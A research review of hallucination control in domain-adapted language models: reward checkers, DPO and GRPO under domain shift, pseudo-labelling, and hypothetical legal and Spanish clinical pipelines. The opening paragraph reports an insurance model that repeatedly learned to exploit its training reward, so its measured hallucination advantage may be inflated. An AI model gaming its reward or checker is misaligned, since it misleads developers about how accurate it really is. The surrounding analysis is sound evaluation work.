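*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0.6% for its insurance model, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. But the same checker supplied both the training reward and the score, so some of this difference may come from the model learning to satisfy the checker. The developers had to add penalties during training because the model repeatedly learned to exploit the reward.

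Factuality training for legal questions can also affect when a model declines to answer. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO made a model refuse less often when it had the right passage and more often when the passage was missing. This is more useful than general caution, which would increase refusals in both cases.

*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a meeting summarisation system whose reward measures how well the names in a summary match those in the source. The reward doesn't require a list of terms for each field, so it should be easy to reuse. But it could miss the error when a summary assigns a task to the wrong person if both people were at the meeting.

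### Is it worth collecting data from the new field?

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the broadest comparison of ways to adapt a model to a new field. It measured preference and safety, not factuality, so its results can help in choosing how to adapt a model but don't show whether the model will hallucinate less.

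In the main experiment, human preferences were available for summaries of Reddit posts, the source field, and the aim was to summarise news articles, the target field. The team compared four strategies:

- Source-only training uses Reddit data for both SFT and preference training.
- Mixed SFT uses examples from both fields, followed by preference training on Reddit pairs.
- Target-field SFT uses only news examples, again followed by preference training on Reddit pairs.
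- Pseudo-labelling has a stronger model write summaries of the news articles. In each preference pair, its summary counts as better and the original human-written one as worse. Both stages of training use this data.

The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of news articles to human-written ones. Before training, it preferred Llama's summaries 16.0% of the time. The SFT row shows the result of training without a preference stage.

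| Training method | Source-only | Mixed SFT | Target-field SFT | Pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of training method. To test whether the gain from pseudo-labelling came from the stronger model's better writing, the team also had that model summarise Reddit posts. DPO on these Reddit pairs gave a win rate of 62.88% on news, compared with 58.09% for DPO on the original human preferences from Reddit and 78.50% for DPO on pairs from news articles. About a quarter of the improvement from 58.09% to 78.50% therefore came from the stronger model's writing and three quarters from using news articles.

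A small amount of target data was enough. With a tenth of the synthetic pairs, DPO still reached 77.1%, and three other methods did slightly better than they did with the full set. Training order also mattered. SFT on news and then Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, but the reverse order gave only 35.2%.

Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO had a win rate of 89.9% on Reddit posts, the source field, and 58.1% on news, while GRPO had 62.6% and 58.8%. They conclude from DPO's drop that it specialises too much in the source field. But the two methods did almost equally well on news, and DPO's drop was larger mainly because it did so much better on Reddit. These figures give a team that only cares about the new field little reason to prefer GRPO.

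The other two experiments show how much the result depends on the change of field and on the judge. Source-only training seemed to lose almost no performance when moved from engineering questions to cooking questions. But when the team told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, such as one that treated a roast turkey as a problem of heat and fat, the win rate of source-only DPO fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of pseudo-labelled DPO rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

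In the safety experiment, training on cybercrime requests did little to make answers to requests about violence safer. After SFT on cybercrime data, only about 40% of Llama's answers to requests about violence were safe, while most methods exceeded 95% with pseudo-labels from the target field. DPO was less reliable with another model, OLMo-3-7B. After SFT on pseudo-labels, 95.6% of its answers were safe, but adding DPO on the same data lowered this to 63.1%.

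### What pseudo-labelling costs

Pseudo-labelling made the summaries monotonous. The team had each model summarise the same article 16 times and measured how much the meaning varied. The score fell from 0.46 after source-only SFT to between 0.07 and 0.08 after pseudo-labelled training with DPO and similar methods. Variety was higher with GRPO, at 0.25. Summaries of unrelated articles also began to follow one template, with phrases such as "The article discusses" and "The author argues". The template appeared in about 10% of pseudo-labelled summaries, a similar rate to the stronger model's own summaries, and in 0.2% of human-written ones.

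Summaries that all sound alike may not bother a hospital, but they would be a problem for methods such as VERI-DPO. These methods choose pairs from several candidate summaries of the same record, and the checker has little to choose between if the candidates are nearly identical.

A more serious problem is that these pairs contain no information about factual accuracy, because the stronger model's summary is always labelled as better, even if it includes an invented detail. Training on such pairs could raise both the win rate and the number of hallucinations, and the RLHF results from Ye and colleagues suggest this is a real risk. For factuality, the stronger model or another checker should judge each summary against its source, as in FeedSum.

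### An illustration: moving a clinical pipeline to court judgments

This hypothetical example draws on the experiments above. A team has a pipeline for summarising English hospital notes. A model drafts several summaries of each note, the team prompts a stronger model to plant errors in some of them, and a checker picks the preference pairs. Coverage controls keep the summaries from shrinking, and clinicians count errors at the end. The team now wants to summarise court judgments.

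**Source texts.** The team must replace the hospital notes with judgments, ideally from many courts and areas of law, because Gu's team found that adding topics helped more than adding questions on the same topics. It should not train the model to imitate lawyers' summaries, because SFT on human-written summaries lowered faithfulness in both the FeedSum experiments and the clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues. Around 5,000 pairs may be enough for a first attempt, since FeedSum achieved most of its gain in faithfulness with that many. The team should keep one court and one area of law out of training and test on them to find out whether the model has only learned the habits of certain courts.

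**Error types.** The team can keep the categories "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed", but also needs some specific to law. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (2024) describes a summary of an Indian judgment that attributes the decision to M. L. Mehta, a US district court judge. The judgment mentions no such judge, only an advocate called K. L. Mehta. Another likely error is presenting one side's argument as the court's finding, because judgments usually set out both sides' arguments before the decision. Lawyers could test the list by sorting 100 real errors from the model's summaries and judging it inadequate if many fit no category.

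**Editing prompts.** Prompts that define harm by diagnosis and treatment are useless here. The team can still plant errors, using edits borrowed from DetailDPO such as changing "shall" to "may", dropping a condition or swapping the parties. Both DetailDPO and the experiments with similar pairs support changing one detail at a time. Lawyers should then compare a sample of pairs without seeing the labels, a check that exposed many wrongly labelled pairs in *SYNFAC-EDIT*. The team should also include some of the model's own mistakes, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

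The team needs to replace MedCAT as the checker. It could use an entailment model and a prompted language model instead, and keep only the pairs on which the two models agree. The prompt can list error types for legal texts, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types for summaries of financial texts, including swapped names, lost negations and omitted qualifiers.

That financial judge combines two verdicts in the opposite way, reporting a hallucination if either verdict flags one. Suppose each verdict catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and their mistakes are independent. Accepting either flag catches 96% of errors and wrongly flags about 10% of true claims. Requiring both catches 64% of errors and wrongly flags only 0.25% of true claims. Accepting either flag is better for finding passages that a lawyer should read, while requiring both is safer for labelling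 individual claims as false. Lawyers would have to label a few hundred claims to show whether either rule works on judgments, and the sample should include arguments that the court rejected.

**Coverage controls.** A new field can keep the principle of rewarding supported claims, but the numerical settings must change. VERI-DPO stops rewarding extra claims after 12, a limit chosen for extracts from hospital records. For court judgments, the team could list a few points that every summary needs, such as who won, on what grounds and what the court ordered. The controls have failed if the trained model makes fewer errors but states the outcome less often than the original model.

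The expert test set must be new, and the lawyers need to agree on annotation rules before they start. The rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow a faithful sentence to omit details or use broader terms. That is reasonable for news, but in a summary of a judgment, "the tenant must pay £5,000" is badly misleading if the court made payment conditional on the landlord making repairs first.

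The team should test four models on this set: the original, the hospital-trained one, the court-trained one, and a control trained on court summaries with random labels, as in the VERI-DPO study. Results from the first three give the transfer ratio, and the control shows how much the checker contributes.

### The same illustration for Spanish discharge summaries

A team that moves its clinical pipeline to a Spanish hospital instead can keep much more of it. The error types still apply, since an invented scan result is the same mistake in Spanish. *ASCRIBE* similarly reused two existing clinical measures for Thai. The main difficulties are the language, the hospital and the checker.

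*Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) offers one way to build a Spanish checker without human labels. A language model writes a faithful summary of a document. It then rewrites the document so that every sentence contradicts the original, and summarises that version. The second summary is therefore unfaithful to the original document. The checker learns to tell the two kinds of summary apart and to explain its verdicts. For hospital notes, the contradictions would have to be subtle, because a checker trained on obvious ones may miss a single changed dose.

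Translated editing prompts could also introduce a new shortcut. If the stronger model's edits read like a translation from English, the worse summaries will contain unnatural Spanish, and DPO may teach the model to write more naturally without making it more faithful. One remedy is to have the stronger model rephrase the better summary too, without changing any facts.

| Part | What to keep | What to replace | Test that would reveal failure |
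|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | The type of document | American notes, with Spanish ones from several hospitals | A hospital that supplied no training data |
| Error types | The whole list, at first | Examples, with Spanish abbreviations and drug names | Errors that clinicians cannot place in the list |
| Editing prompts | The definition of a harmful edit | The wording and examples | Whether readers can spot the edited summary without seeing the notes |
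| Checker | The three labels | The English-trained model, unless it passes the test | Catch rate and false alarms on claims labelled by Spanish-speaking clinicians |
| Coverage controls | The scoring formula | Limits on length and number of claims | Number of supported claims per summary |
| Expert test set | The annotation guidelines | The notes and the annotators | Agreement between two clinicians who work separately |

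The team could save money by using Spanish notes for SFT and English pairs for DPO. This is target-field SFT, which did not help DPO on news. Its win rate was 56.8%, against 58.1% with source-only training. Adding English notes to the SFT stage would make it mixed SFT, which reached 68.5%. With either strategy, the obvious Spanish examples for SFT are physicians' discharge summaries, and a model that imitates them might write more like a Spanish doctor but also invent more. An inexpensive first experiment would compare this model with one trained on a few hundred Spanish pairs, and have clinicians count the unsupported statements in both.
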